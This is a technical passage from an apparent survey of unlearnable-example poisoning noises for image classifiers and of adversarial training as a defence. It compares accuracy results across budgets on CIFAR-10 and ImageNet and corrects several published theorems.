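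The best ordinary classifier weights each feature in proportion to its average. Adversarial training first shrinks each average towards zero by $e_a$, and gives no weight to a feature whose average is smaller than $e_a$ in magnitude. With $e_a=2\eta$, it gives the reversed features no weight and shrinks the averages of the strengthened features from $3\eta$ to $\eta$, their original value.

The table applies these rules with $\sigma=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $d=10{,}000$. It gives accuracy on clean data in percent, calculated from the model.

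| Weak features in the training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| Reversed | 50.0 | 84.1 |
| Strengthened | 89.7 | 92.1 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unchanged data because it discards weak but useful features. It limits the damage from reversed features without restoring the lost information, and it recovers almost everything when features have been strengthened.

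Adversarial training can also remove the influence of reversed features with a smaller budget than the theorem requires. The publisher uses half of the $2\eta$ to cancel the genuine signal and the other half to create a false one, so an adversarial budget of $\eta$ is enough.

The model understates the harm from strengthened features because its ordinary classifier is the best possible one for the altered data and keeps using the strong feature. A deep network may instead learn the easiest pattern and little else.

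### Tests with equal budgets

Tao and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with both budgets at 8/255. They used DeepConfuse, in which a second network generates the noise, and five simple kinds of noise. Adversarial noise pushes an image towards a chosen wrong class, and helpful noise pushes it towards the right one. Each had a sample-wise and a class-wise form, and the fifth kind was random class-wise noise. The table shows a ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on clean test images, from single runs.

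| CIFAR-10 with | Ordinary training | Training with random perturbations | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 |
| DeepConfuse | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 |
| Adversarial, sample-wise | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 |
| Helpful, sample-wise | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 |
| Adversarial, class-wise | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 |
| Helpful, class-wise | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 |
| Random class-wise | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 |

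Adversarial training on poisoned data comes within about two and a half points of the accuracy it reaches on clean data. Random perturbations of the same maximum size do very little, so the trainer has to target the features the network relies on. The main drawback is that adversarial training lowers accuracy by nine points even without poisoning. FAT, a variant with milder perturbations, reduces that loss to seven points and does better than the standard version on every noise except class-wise adversarial noise.

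The trainer can use regions other than a small box around each image, as long as they contain the clean images. Tao and colleagues show this with images that stack an MNIST digit on a CIFAR-10 picture, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. A VGG-16 trained normally classifies 99.9% of these correctly, but only 49.1% when the digits are random. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel value, but the network still relied on the digits. Tao and colleagues instead let the perturbation change the digit completely and left the picture alone, which raised accuracy with random digits to 91.2%. They could do this because they knew where the shortcut was, which a trainer using scraped photographs usually doesn't know.

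### Accuracy as the adversarial budget rises

A trainer who doesn't know the publisher's budget has to guess how large $e_a$ should be. Zhu, Yu and Gao kept the noise at 8/255 and varied the adversarial budget from 0 to 16/255. They left out cropping and mirroring to match the setting of their theorems. The table gives percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Adversarial budget | Region-16 | Error-minimising, sample-wise | RobustEM |
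|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.86 | 10.09 | 25.30 |
| 1/255 | 24.32 | 10.01 | 24.92 |
| 2/255 | 29.57 | 10.13 | 28.50 |
| 3/255 | 50.09 | 18.64 | 33.74 |
| 4/255 | 72.13 | 69.92 | 46.01 |
| 6/255 | 77.03 | 76.53 | 76.69 |
| 8/255 | 72.65 | 72.13 | 72.19 |
| 12/255 | 67.65 | 67.23 | 63.16 |
| 16/255 | 62.78 | 61.70 | 53.34 |

(The figures in the first row are identical to those the paper gives for training with cropping and mirroring, so the researchers probably reused them.)

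With a budget of 2/255, adversarial training can cancel at most a quarter of the 8/255 noise. The remaining 6/255 still makes the labels easy to predict, so the network learns it. Accuracy rises steeply at larger budgets, and for region and error-minimising noise most of the recovery comes by 4/255, half the budget that the guarantee requires.

Zhu, Yu and Gao attribute the recovery to a loss of linear separability, but that loss comes too late to explain it. They argue that at an adversarial budget of 6/255, the remaining 2/255 of the noise is too little to make the data separable. But most of the recovery has already happened at a budget of 4/255, when 4/255 of the noise may remain. In their own measurements, region and error-minimising noise of that size still make the data almost completely separable.

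A more likely explanation is that adversarial training only has to make the noise less useful than the picture, even if the noise could still predict the labels. It perturbs the features the network currently relies on. A perturbation of 4/255 halves the strength of an 8/255 noise pattern, but it weakens broad features of a photograph, such as a dark animal on bright grass, by a smaller fraction because their pixel differences are much larger. Learning the picture then reduces the loss more than learning the noise does.

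Beyond 6/255, accuracy falls because adversarial training makes the network use less of the image's fine detail. From 6/255 to 8/255, it falls by 4.3 to 4.5 points for all three noises, which suggests that the noise contributes little to the decline over that range. At 16/255, RobustEM is more than eight points below the other two, a gap that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness doesn't explain.

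The best budget also depends on the noise and the training recipe. With cropping and mirroring, Fu and colleagues measured 71.43% accuracy on error-minimising noise at an adversarial budget of only 2/255, compared with 10.13% in the table. Tao and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the noise to 0.5 and found that the best adversarial budget was about 0.4 for the class-wise adversarial and helpful noises and about 0.25 for the sample-wise ones. A budget of 0.1 removed most of the effect of random class-wise noise. A trainer can therefore often use a smaller budget than the guarantee requires and lose less accuracy.

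### RobustEM

Ordinary error-minimising noise lowers the loss on the altered image itself. The trainer's perturbation raises the loss again, and the network then has something to learn from the picture. Fu and colleagues designed RobustEM to lower the loss that remains after this perturbation. If $r$ is the adversarial budget that the publisher expects the trainer to use, the publisher solves

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le e_p}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\;\max_{\|a_i\|_\infty\le r}\;\ell\big(f'_\theta(t(x_i+\delta_i)+a_i),\,y_i\big).$$

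The innermost maximum imitates the trainer. The middle minimum looks for noise that keeps the loss low despite the trainer's perturbation, and the outer minimum trains the source model. The letter $t$ stands for a random transformation such as a crop or a mirror image, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over such transformations. For each batch, the publisher does the following:

1. Draw several random transformations and apply each to the images with their current noise.
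2. For each transformed version, run PGD to find the perturbation that raises the loss most.
3. Hold these perturbations fixed, average the gradients of the loss over the versions, and move the noise one step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 a fixed number of times, then update the source model on a transformed and perturbed version of the batch.

Every small change to the noise requires several complete PGD searches, which is why RobustEM takes so long to make.

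The publisher has to assume a budget $r$ smaller than $e_p$. Leaving the transformations aside, if $r\ge e_p$ the imitated trainer can cancel whatever noise the publisher chooses, so the innermost maximum is never lower than the loss on the clean image. Fu and colleagues derive this as a condition on the publisher's settings, but it is the same inequality that gives the trainer's guarantee.

The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noise of 8/255, in percent.

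| Trainer's budget | No noise | Error-minimising | RobustEM, $r=2/255$ | RobustEM, $r=4/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66 | 13.20 | 20.60 | 27.09 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 22.60 | 28.21 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 25.41 | 30.69 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 46.18 | 35.80 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 75.14 | 48.16 |

Noise made for an adversarial training budget of 2/255 loses most of its effect when the budget is 4/255. Noise made for 4/255 works better at that budget, but is somewhat weaker against smaller budgets and ordinary training. A publisher who doesn't know the budget is safer assuming a high one, since a few extra points of model accuracy at small budgets matter less than a jump to 75%.

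Averaging over transformations is essential. Without it, the trainer's cropping and mirroring were enough to make the noise ineffective. Noise made for a budget of 4/255 left accuracy at 89.41% when the trainer used that budget, practically the same as for clean data.

The effect also depends on the network. At an adversarial budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 reached 40.65% and a VGG-16 reached 65.23%, while a DenseNet-121 reached 81.48%, compared with 83.27% on clean data.

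Leaving some images clean also weakens the protection. Fu and colleagues added noise to 80% of the training images and compared training on the whole mixture with training on only the clean 20%. At an adversarial budget of 2/255, accuracy was 82.98% with the mixture and 83.37% with the clean images alone, so the noisy images contributed nothing. At 4/255, accuracy was 88.09% with the mixture and 79.41% with the clean images alone, so the network learned a good deal from the noisy images, even though it reached only 48.16% when every image had noise.

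### Stable error-minimising noise

In *Stable Unlearnable Example*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested which part of this procedure makes the noise robust. RobustEM uses adversarial perturbations when it trains the source model and again when it optimises the noise. The researchers removed one use at a time and then adversarially trained a network on the resulting data with a budget of 4/255.

| Perturbation when training the source model | Perturbation when optimising the noise | Accuracy (%) | Time to make the noise |
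|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial (RobustEM) | 46.72 | 22 hours |
| None | Adversarial | 88.28 | 15 hours |
| Adversarial | None | 37.90 | 6 hours |
| Adversarial | Random (SEM) | 30.26 | 6 hours |

Adversarially training the source model was essential, but perturbing the noise adversarially made the noise less effective. The innermost maximum, the main new idea in RobustEM, is therefore counterproductive when the publisher updates the noise.

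Stable error-minimising noise, or SEM, keeps the adversarially trained source model but optimises the noise against random rather than worst-case perturbations. The publisher draws each perturbation's values at random between $-r$ and $r$ instead of searching for them with PGD. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that worst-case perturbations are too similar, which makes noise tuned to them unstable, and that random ones are more varied. They support this hypothesis with a correlation across training steps.

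The choice of source model matters because an adversarially trained one has learned to ignore patterns that a small perturbation can remove. Noise that lowers its loss must therefore use patterns that survive such a perturbation, and the trainer's network is likely to respond to the same patterns.

With $r$ equal to the trainer's budget, SEM held accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11.49% at 2/255 and 31.92% at 4/255, against 25.41% and 48.16% for RobustEM. This comparison assumes the publisher knows the trainer's budget. When the trainer used 4/255, noise made for 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255 left accuracy at 67.52%, 35.63% and 62.09% respectively. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe the loss of protection from such mismatches as slight, which fits only the 35.63% result. Accuracy also doesn't fall steadily as the noise budget nears the trainer's, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

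SEM shares some of RobustEM's weaknesses. A DenseNet-121 trained on SEM data still reached 77.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, SEM barely lowered a VGG-16's accuracy, from 57.14% on clean data to 57.11%, although RobustEM lowered it to 48.85%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also tested a case closer to the privacy use, using photographs of ten people from the FaceScrub collection, 1,020 for training and 180 for testing. Adversarial training at 4/255 reached 50.56% test accuracy when the training photographs were clean, 11.11% when they carried SEM noise and 11.48% when they carried RobustEM noise. Guessing would give 10%. Ordinary error-minimising noise also held accuracy to 19.72%, although adversarial training with the same budget defeats it on CIFAR-10. With only about a hundred training photographs per person, the faces may be so hard to learn that even a weakened shortcut remains easier.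 Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on the clean photographs, from 68.89% with ordinary training to 50.56%.

### Inducing noise and entangled features

Inducing noise, which Wang, Wang and Wang proposed in 2021, also targets adversarial training. Zhu, Yu and Gao cite a result in which adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 failed against inducing noise of 16/255. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the clean images can lie 8/255 outside the region that the training covers. Even if the trainer cancels as much noise as possible, up to 8/255 can remain, which is as much as most unlearnable examples start with. The drawback for the publisher is that people can see the larger noise more easily.

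Wen and colleagues proposed entangled features (EntF) in 2023. The publisher adds noise that makes images of different classes more alike in the features that an adversarially trained network relies on, rather than adding a shortcut that survives the trainer's perturbation. The adversarial risk then stays high, so the guarantee is weak even when $e_a\ge e_p$.

Suppose a feature has the value $-m$ in one class and $+m$ in the other. Adversarial training can use the feature if $e_a<m$, because the regions of radius $e_a$ around the two values don't overlap. If the publisher moves both values towards zero by $e_p$, the condition becomes $e_a<m-e_p$. With both budgets at 8/255, adversarial training can no longer use features with $m$ between 8/255 and 16/255. Ordinary training still can, because their values differ between the classes.

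This fits the measurements of Zhu, Miao and colleagues. A ResNet-18 trained normally on data with entangled features reached 91.96% accuracy, only 2.5 points lower than on clean data. With adversarial training, accuracy was 9 to 12 points lower than on clean data at every budget from 2/255 to 8/255. The loss was 10.6 points at 2/255, slightly more than at 8/255, although Zhu, Miao and colleagues write that this noise is ineffective against small adversarial budgets.

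Entangled features therefore make adversarial training less effective without making the data unlearnable. A trainer who skipped it would do well, but would need clean images or some knowledge of the noise to know that skipping it was safe.

### Which noises work at which budget

In March 2026, Zhu, Miao and colleagues published a comparison of ten kinds of noise, all limited to 8/255. One is their own, which gives images of the same class similar features in a deep network. The table shows a ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The first column is for ordinary training, and the others are labelled with the adversarial budget used in training.

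| CIFAR-10 with | Ordinary | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
| Autoregressive | 17.41 | 92.45 | 89.81 | 87.09 | 84.54 |
| Transferable | 11.25 | 91.70 | 89.29 | 86.07 | 84.10 |
| NTGA | 23.11 | 87.87 | 88.36 | 86.27 | 84.22 |
| Error-minimising | 24.17 | 52.81 | 84.29 | 85.42 | 84.57 |
| Error-maximising | 11.21 | 22.48 | 88.14 | 85.48 | 82.70 |
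| Game-theoretic | 12.04 | 17.66 | 71.21 | 86.54 | 84.37 |
| RobustEM | 22.94 | 30.64 | 39.45 | 81.91 | 85.99 |
| SEM | 14.78 | 19.41 | 29.77 | 86.82 | 85.99 |
| Entangled features | 91.96 | 81.38 | 77.95 | 76.84 | 75.72 |
| Zhu, Miao and colleagues' own | 9.95 | 17.39 | 31.79 | 45.55 | 70.56 |

Autoregressive and transferable noise work well against ordinary training, but they have a negligible effect once the trainer uses adversarial training with a quarter of the publisher's budget. The result for error-maximising noise at 2/255 is uncertain because Fu and colleagues measured 90.53% with the targeted version at that budget, compared with 22.48% here. Differences in how the noise was made may explain the gap.

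Zhu, Miao and colleagues conclude that RobustEM and SEM work only when the adversarial budget is below half the poison budget. However, their table shows both methods still working at exactly half (4/255) and failing at 6/255. They didn't test 5/255, so the limit lies between half and three quarters of the poison budget.

This limit may depend partly on the publisher's settings. The main experiments in the RobustEM and SEM papers used noise made for a trainer's budget of at most 4/255, and the comparison probably does too. The method allows any assumed budget below $e_p$, so a publisher could make either noise for 6/255. Such noise might still work against a larger trainer's budget, although the publisher would have less of their own budget left to build a shortcut.

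The noise of Zhu, Miao and colleagues is the only one in the table that seriously lowers accuracy at 6/255. At 8/255, where the guarantee applies, it still lowers accuracy by 14.5 points compared with clean data. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the clean loss only by the adversarial risk, and the noise may have raised that risk. The drop in accuracy is still much smaller than under ordinary training, and a model with 70.56% accuracy has clearly learned a lot from the images.

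For a trainer who doesn't know which noise the data contain, 8/255 is the safest of these budgets. The lowest accuracy at 8/255 is 70.56%, compared with 45.55% at 6/255 and 29.77% at 4/255. Mean accuracy over the ten noises is also highest at 8/255, at 82.3%. If the data turn out to be clean, training at this budget lowers accuracy by about nine points. This advice depends on the noise staying within 8/255. DUNE, whose colour shifts can be larger, withstood adversarial training in its designers' tests.

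Adversarial training isn't necessarily the trainer's best option, even against noise of at most 8/255. Zhu, Miao and colleagues also tested JPEG compression on seven of these noises, including RobustEM and their own. Ordinary training on images compressed at quality 20 reached between 81.59% and 86.68% accuracy. For their own noise it reached 85.26%, about 15 points more than adversarial training. Compression also takes far less computation. But it has no comparable guarantee, and publishers can already make noise that survives it, such as convolutional noise and DUNE.

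## Proven bounds between the poison budget and the adversarial budget

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with half the budget required by Tao and colleagues' 2021 guarantee often recovers most of the lost accuracy, though some noises, such as RobustEM, still work against it. The guarantee explains neither result because it covers only adversarial budgets at least as large as the publisher's. Zhu, Yu and Gao studied how much noise the publisher needs when the adversarial budget is smaller. Two of their theorems give an amount of noise sufficient to survive adversarial training, in a certain sense. A third is meant to show how much noise a publisher needs to make a dataset linearly separable.

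### The adversarial training set

Write $S'$ for the poisoned dataset. Its adversarial training set contains every image that the trainer's perturbation could produce:

$$\mathcal B(S',e_a)=\{(x'+a,\,y)\;:\;(x',y)\in S',\;\|a\|_\infty\le e_a\}.$$

Each altered image becomes a box of infinitely many images, with sides of length $2e_a$. Theorems 6.2 and 6.3 give conditions under which some noise makes the images in all the boxes linearly separable, so that one linear classifier labels them all correctly.

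Neither theorem proves that a deep network trained on the set fails on clean images. Zhu, Yu and Gao make that connection by citing earlier research, which found that networks start by learning a nearly linear function, and their own measurements, which showed that a network trained on class-wise error-minimising noise behaves almost linearly. That network seems to have had ordinary training, so the measurement may not carry over to adversarial training. Separability also means only that a linear solution exists. The trainer's network can find a different solution that uses the image content, as DenseNet-121 did with random class-wise noise.

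A later experiment also suggests that separability is not enough. Liu, Chen and Zhang made their noise with only a linear classifier, so it should be easy for a linear classifier to use. Adversarial training with a budget of 2/255 still gave 78.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.31% for clean data. At 4/255 the figures were 83.36% and 86.41%. If their noise had the usual size of 8/255, at least 6/255 of it was left at the smaller budget. Region and error-minimising noise of that size make CIFAR-10 more than 99% separable. This evidence is indirect because they didn't measure how separable their own noise remained.

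### Enough noise to cancel the trainer's perturbation

By Theorem 6.3, if noise of size $e_0$ can make a dataset linearly separable, then noise of size $e_0+e_a$ can do the same for the adversarial training set.

The proof uses class-wise noise. Suppose the publisher has one pattern $v_k$ per class, with every entry equal to $+e_0$ or $-e_0$. Suppose also that the patterns work as the weights of a linear classifier, as in the proof of Theorem 4.1. For every image $x$ of class $y$ and every other class $k$, this means

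$$(x+v_y)\cdot(v_y-v_k)>0.$$

1. **Enlarge the patterns.** The publisher adds $v_y+e_a\operatorname{sign}(v_y)$ to each image of class $y$. This is the same pattern with entries of size $e_0+e_a$.
2. **Let the trainer respond.** The trainer adds any perturbation $a$ whose entries are at most $e_a$ in size. The lead of class $y$ over class $k$ is now
$$(x+v_y)\cdot(v_y-v_k)\;+\;\big(e_a\operatorname{sign}(v_y)+a\big)\cdot(v_y-v_k).$$
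3. **Check the original lead.** The term on the left is positive by assumption.
4. **Check the added part one pixel value at a time.** Where the two patterns agree, $v_y-v_k$ is zero and nothing changes. Where they differ, $v_y-v_k$ equals $2v_y$, so pixel value $j$ contributes $2e_0\,(e_a+a_j\operatorname{sign}(v_{y,j}))$. Since $a_j$ is at most $e_a$ in size, this is never negative.
5. **Combine them.** The lead stays positive for every perturbation within the trainer's budget, so the same linear classifier gets the whole box right.

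At best, the trainer can subtract $e_a$ from the pattern everywhere. This leaves the original pattern of size $e_0$, which was already enough.

The argument treats each image separately, so it is still useful when the classifier makes a few mistakes. With random class-wise noise of 8/255, the classifier labelled 49,963 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images correctly. Doubling the same patterns to 16/255 ensures that those images are still classified correctly under every perturbation of up to 8/255, as long as the publisher doesn't have to clip pixel values.

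As printed, Theorem 6.3 covers any noise that makes a dataset separable, but its proof covers only patterns of the kind above. The general statement is false for three or more classes. One counterexample uses single-pixel images with brightness 0.49 in one class, 0.50 in another and 0.51 in the third. A linear classifier separates them without any noise, so $e_0$ is zero. With $e_a=0.03$, each image spreads over an interval 0.06 wide. The three intervals don't overlap only if the outer two centres are more than 0.12 apart, but noise of 0.03 can move those centres at most 0.08 apart.

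The middle class is the problem because it must be separated from a neighbour on each side, and no single shift helps against both. With two classes there is only one direction to shift, so the general statement holds. It also holds for the $\pm e_0$ patterns, because at any pixel value the correct class needs the same shift against every class that differs from it.

A converse, which the paper doesn't include, holds for any noise and any number of classes. If the publisher uses noise of size $e_p$ and the trainer can change each entry by up to $e_a$, the adversarial training set can be linearly separable only if noise of size $e_p-e_a$ could already separate the dataset. To prove this, suppose the trainer shrinks every entry of the publisher's noise towards zero by $e_a$. The resulting images carry noise of at most $e_p-e_a$ and all belong to the adversarial training set, so they must be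 linearly separable if the whole set is. When $e_a\ge e_p$, the set contains the clean images themselves, so no noise can make it separable for CIFAR-10, whose clean images aren't linearly separable.

### The factor of four

Theorem 6.2 compares the budgets by their ratio. If

$$e^{-d\,e_a^2/8}+e^{-d/50}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2NC},$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $C$ the number of classes and $d$ the number of pixel values, then class-wise noise of size at most $4e_a$ exists that makes the adversarial training set linearly separable.

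The proof draws random patterns with entries $+4e_a$ or $-4e_a$ and splits each in two. One half, of size $2e_a$, makes the images linearly separable by Theorem 4.1. The other half, also $2e_a$, counteracts the trainer. (The printed proof gets a sign wrong when it works out the length of $v_y-v_k$. Counting the pixel values where the patterns differ, as in step 4 above, repairs it.)

The factor of four is larger than it needs to be. Theorem 6.3 shows that $e_a$ is enough to cancel the trainer's perturbation, so half of the noise that the proof reserves for this is unnecessary, and the total falls to $3e_a$. The part that separates the images can shrink too. With $e_0=1.5\,e_a$, the exponent in Theorem 4.1 becomes

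$$\frac{d\,(1.5\,e_a)^2}{18}=\frac{d\,e_a^2}{8},$$

which is the exponent in the condition of Theorem 6.2. Whenever that condition holds, noise of $1.5\,e_a$ therefore separates the images with positive probability, and a total of $2.5\,e_a$ survives the trainer.

The ratio of 2.5 is the worst case. The noise needed to separate the images doesn't grow with the trainer's budget $e_a$, so the ratio of the poison budget to $e_a$ approaches one as $e_a$ increases. On CIFAR-10 with $e_a=60/255$, Theorem 6.2 gives a poison budget of 240/255, while Theorem 6.3 with the proven value of $e_0$ gives 133/255. Zhu, Yu and Gao acknowledge that tighter bounds than Theorem 6.2 are possible.

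### What the theorems give for real datasets

The budgets in the table are calculated from the two theorems and are not published results. Each is rounded up to the next multiple of 1/255. The last column uses the $e_0$ at which Theorem 4.1 starts to give a positive probability.

| Dataset | Smallest $e_a$ for Theorem 6.2 | Poison budget at that $e_a$ | Proven $e_0$ | Theorem 6.3's poison budget for $e_a=8/255$ |
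|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49/255 | 194/255 | 73/255 | 81/255 |
| ImageNet, first 100 classes, 224 pixels | 8/255 | 31/255 | 12/255 | 20/255 |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes, 224 pixels | 9/255 | 35/255 | 13/255 | 21/255 |

Theorem 6.2 has no practical use for CIFAR-10. Noise of 194/255 changes every pixel value by about three quarters of the range. This would push a value between 0.24 and 0.76 out of the range in either direction, and the proof does not account for clipping.

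The ImageNet results are closer to budgets that people use. Some experiments allow noise of 16/255. At that size, Theorem 6.3 guarantees that some noise makes the full dataset's adversarial training set separable for adversarial budgets up to 3/255. The limit is 4/255 for the 100-class subset, but separability is a weaker sign of harm there because the subset's clean images are probably separable already.

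Zhu, Yu and Gao nevertheless present CIFAR-10 results as confirmation of Theorem 6.2. Noise of 8/255 defeated adversarial training with a budget of 2/255, exactly a quarter of the noise budget. But the theorem requires the left-hand side of its condition to be at most 0.000001, and at $e_a=2/255$ it is about 0.98. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the ratio of a quarter has no special significance at that budget. The experiment also used region, error-minimising and RobustEM noise, while the theorem is about random class-wise patterns.

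Theorem 6.3 is more informative with a measured $e_0$ than with the proven one. In practice, random class-wise noise of about 8/255 is enough to separate CIFAR-10, so noise of 16/255 should make the adversarial training set separable when the adversarial budget $e_a$ is 8/255. Zhu, Yu and Gao use this to explain why adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 failed against the 16/255 inducing noise of Wang, Wang and Wang.

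The sizes are consistent with that explanation, but the type of noise isn't. In Zhu, Yu and Gao's own detection test, a linear classifier reached only 53.37% on inducing noise, compared with 46.53% on clean images. The noise probably survives for some reason other than linear separability. Sources also disagree about its size. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) put the budget of Wang, Wang and Wang at 32/255 and report that the noise also harmed models trained with an adversarial budget of 16/255. The gap between the two budgets is at least 8/255 in both accounts.

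### A lower bound on separating noise

Theorem 6.4 is meant to show that very small noise can't make a dataset linearly separable. It concerns a linear classifier with weights $w_k$ and the hinge loss

$$\ell(x,y)=\sum_{k\ne y}\max\big(0,\;1-(w_y-w_k)\cdot x\big),$$

which is zero when the correct class leads every other class by at least 1. (The classifier's constants cancel in the proof and are left out.) For each class, add up the absolute values of its weights, and write $\|W\|$ for the largest of these sums.

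Suppose the classifier's average loss is at least $\mu_1$ on the clean images. On the altered images its average loss is $K$, and $K+\|W\|$ is at most $\mu_2$. If $\mu_1>\mu_2$, the noise must change some pixel value by at least

$$\frac{\mu_1}{2\,\mu_2\,(C-1)}.$$

The proof follows the fall in the loss:

1. The noise lowers the average loss from at least $\mu_1$ to $K$, so it lowers the loss on some image by at least $\mu_1-K$.
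2. The loss on that image is a sum of $C-1$ terms, one for each wrong class. At least one term, for some class $k$, falls by $(\mu_1-K)/(C-1)$ or more.
3. That term can't change by more than the noise changes the score difference, which is $|(w_y-w_k)\cdot\delta|$. This is at most $2\|W\|\,\|\delta\|_\infty$, and $\|W\|$ is at most $\mu_2-K$.
4. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives
$$\|\delta\|_\infty\;\ge\;\frac{\mu_1-K}{2\,(\mu_2-K)\,(C-1)}.$$
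5. Since $\mu_1>\mu_2$, subtracting $K$ from both makes their ratio larger or leaves it unchanged. Dropping $K$ therefore gives the bound in the theorem.

(The printed proof picks an image with a clean loss of at least $\mu_1$ and assumes that its altered loss is at most $K$, which needn't be true of the same image. Choosing the image by the fall in its loss, as in step 1, avoids the problem.)

The theorem's premise, that $\mu_1$ is larger than $\mu_2$, is restrictive because it makes the bound always larger than $1/(2(C-1))$ for $C$ classes. For ten classes that is 1/18, or about 14/255. In experiments, noise of 8/255 makes CIFAR-10 almost perfectly separable, so the premise must fail for that noise, whichever weights the classifier uses. The theorem does not apply to any noise below 14/255 on a ten-class dataset. With two classes, the premise would require a budget of more than half the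 range.

By a rough estimate, the premise is far from holding for random class-wise noise of 8/255. If the noise patterns serve as weights, their total size $\|W\|$ must reach about 32 for the noise to give the correct class a typical lead of 1, so $\mu_2$ is at least 32. The same weights respond only weakly to clean images, so each of the nine wrong classes adds about 1 to the loss on those images, and $\mu_1$ is at most about 9.

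Zhu, Yu and Gao cite Theorem 6.4 for their claim that the 2/255 of noise left by an adversarial budget of 6/255 is too little to separate CIFAR-10. The theorem can't support that claim, because a classifier can compensate for smaller noise with larger weights, as step 4 shows. Ruling out noise of 2/255 would require a fact about the dataset that limits what large weights can do.

The claim that noise of 2/255 is too small to make the dataset separable rests on measurements of region and error-minimising noise, but noise designed specifically for a linear classifier might do better. Even a proof of the claim would not settle whether noise that small can lower accuracy, because RobustEM lowers accuracy without making CIFAR-10 separable.

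### Between proven separability and the guarantee

The table shows the range of adversarial budgets for which the theorems and Tao and colleagues' 2021 guarantee prove nothing either way. The two CIFAR-10 rows use the measured $e_0$ of about 8/255, since the proven value gives no result for noise this small.

| Dataset and poison budget | Separable adversarial training set possible up to | Undecided range | Guarantee applies from |
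|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0 | 0 to 8/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 to 16/255 | 16/255 |
| ImageNet, all classes, 16/255 | 3/255 (proven) | 3/255 to 16/255 | 16/255 |

The proven bounds leave every adversarial budget below 8/255 undecided in the standard experiment, which uses poison noise of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. These include the budgets at which ten-step adversarial training restores most of the accuracy.

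The point in the range at which learning recovers depends on the training method as well as the noise. Zhu, Yu and Gao repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with a single-step search, which computes the gradient once and moves each pixel value accordingly. They also ran the ten-step version on CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy on clean images, in percent, for noise of 8/255 and without cropping or mirroring.

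| Adversarial budget | CIFAR-10, single-step, error-minimising | CIFAR-10, single-step, RobustEM | CIFAR-100, ten-step, error-minimising | CIFAR-100, ten-step, RobustEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 10.00 | 26.37 | 6.61 | 10.37 |
| 4/255 | 10.57 | 32.14 | 47.10 | 19.95 |
| 6/255 | 23.70 | 47.16 | 44.23 | 42.31 |
| 8/255 | 70.78 | 65.07 | 40.30 | 35.42 |
| 12/255 | 71.04 | 72.83 | 34.38 | 24.70 |
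| 16/255 | 63.29 | 61.18 | 28.86 | 18.21 |

When the adversarial search takes a single step, error-minimising noise still works at 6/255, where ten steps gave 76.53% accuracy. Zhu, Yu and Gao describe the two searches as giving comparable accuracy. This is roughly true of the best result for each noise, but not at equal budgets. The theorems and the guarantee assume that the trainer considers every perturbation in the box. A weaker search may miss the perturbation that cancels the noise, so training with it probably behaves like exact training with a smaller budget.

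On CIFAR-100, ten-step training recovers at about the same budgets as on CIFAR-10. The number of classes appears in Theorem 4.1 only through a logarithm, and it seems to make little difference to the size of the gap the publisher needs.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues found that RobustEM and stable error-minimising noise still work when the trainer's adversarial budget is half the publisher's poison budget, so a factor of four isn't the practical limit either.

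A bound on the trained model's error would avoid the doubtful inference from separability to failure. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes such bounds for a given training procedure and poisoning limit by tracking the highest and lowest error the model could have as training proceeds. In one experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons learned to predict household electricity use. The bounds remained informative even when the poisoning could affect the entire dataset.

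The bounds loosened as the researchers allowed more poisoned examples or larger changes, and they loosened faster at higher learning rates. Larger batches tightened them, because a fixed number of poisoned examples then had less influence. Computing useful bounds like these for a ResNet-18 and 50,000 images is much harder, and the result doesn't tighten Theorem 6.2 or 6.3. The upper bound would also mainly help the trainer, since a publisher would need a high lower bound on the error for clean images.

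### The larger budget needed for robustness

So far, the trainer has wanted accuracy on ordinary images. Tao and colleagues (2022) consider a trainer who also wants the model to withstand adversarial noise at test time, and they show that this requires a larger adversarial budget.

Their general result extends the 2021 guarantee to models that should withstand perturbations of size $r$. A trainer with a budget of $e_p+r$ can use $e_p$ to cancel the publisher's noise and the remaining $r$ to perturb the clean image. The worst loss within $e_p+r$ of the altered image is therefore at least as large as the worst loss within $r$ of the clean one. Setting $r$ to zero gives the 2021 guarantee. Tao and colleagues set $r=e_p$, so an adversarial budget of $2e_p$ is always sufficient.

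To find out whether the trainer needs such a large budget, they return to the Gaussian model of their earlier paper, which has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones of average size $\eta$. If the publisher strengthens every feature by $e_p$, adversarial training with $e_a=e_p$ exactly undoes the change, and the trainer gets the classifier that ordinary training on clean data would have produced. That classifier is accurate but easy to fool, because an attacker can reverse thousands of weak features at once. The classifier stops using the weak features only at $e_a=e_p+\eta$, which shrinks their averages to zero.

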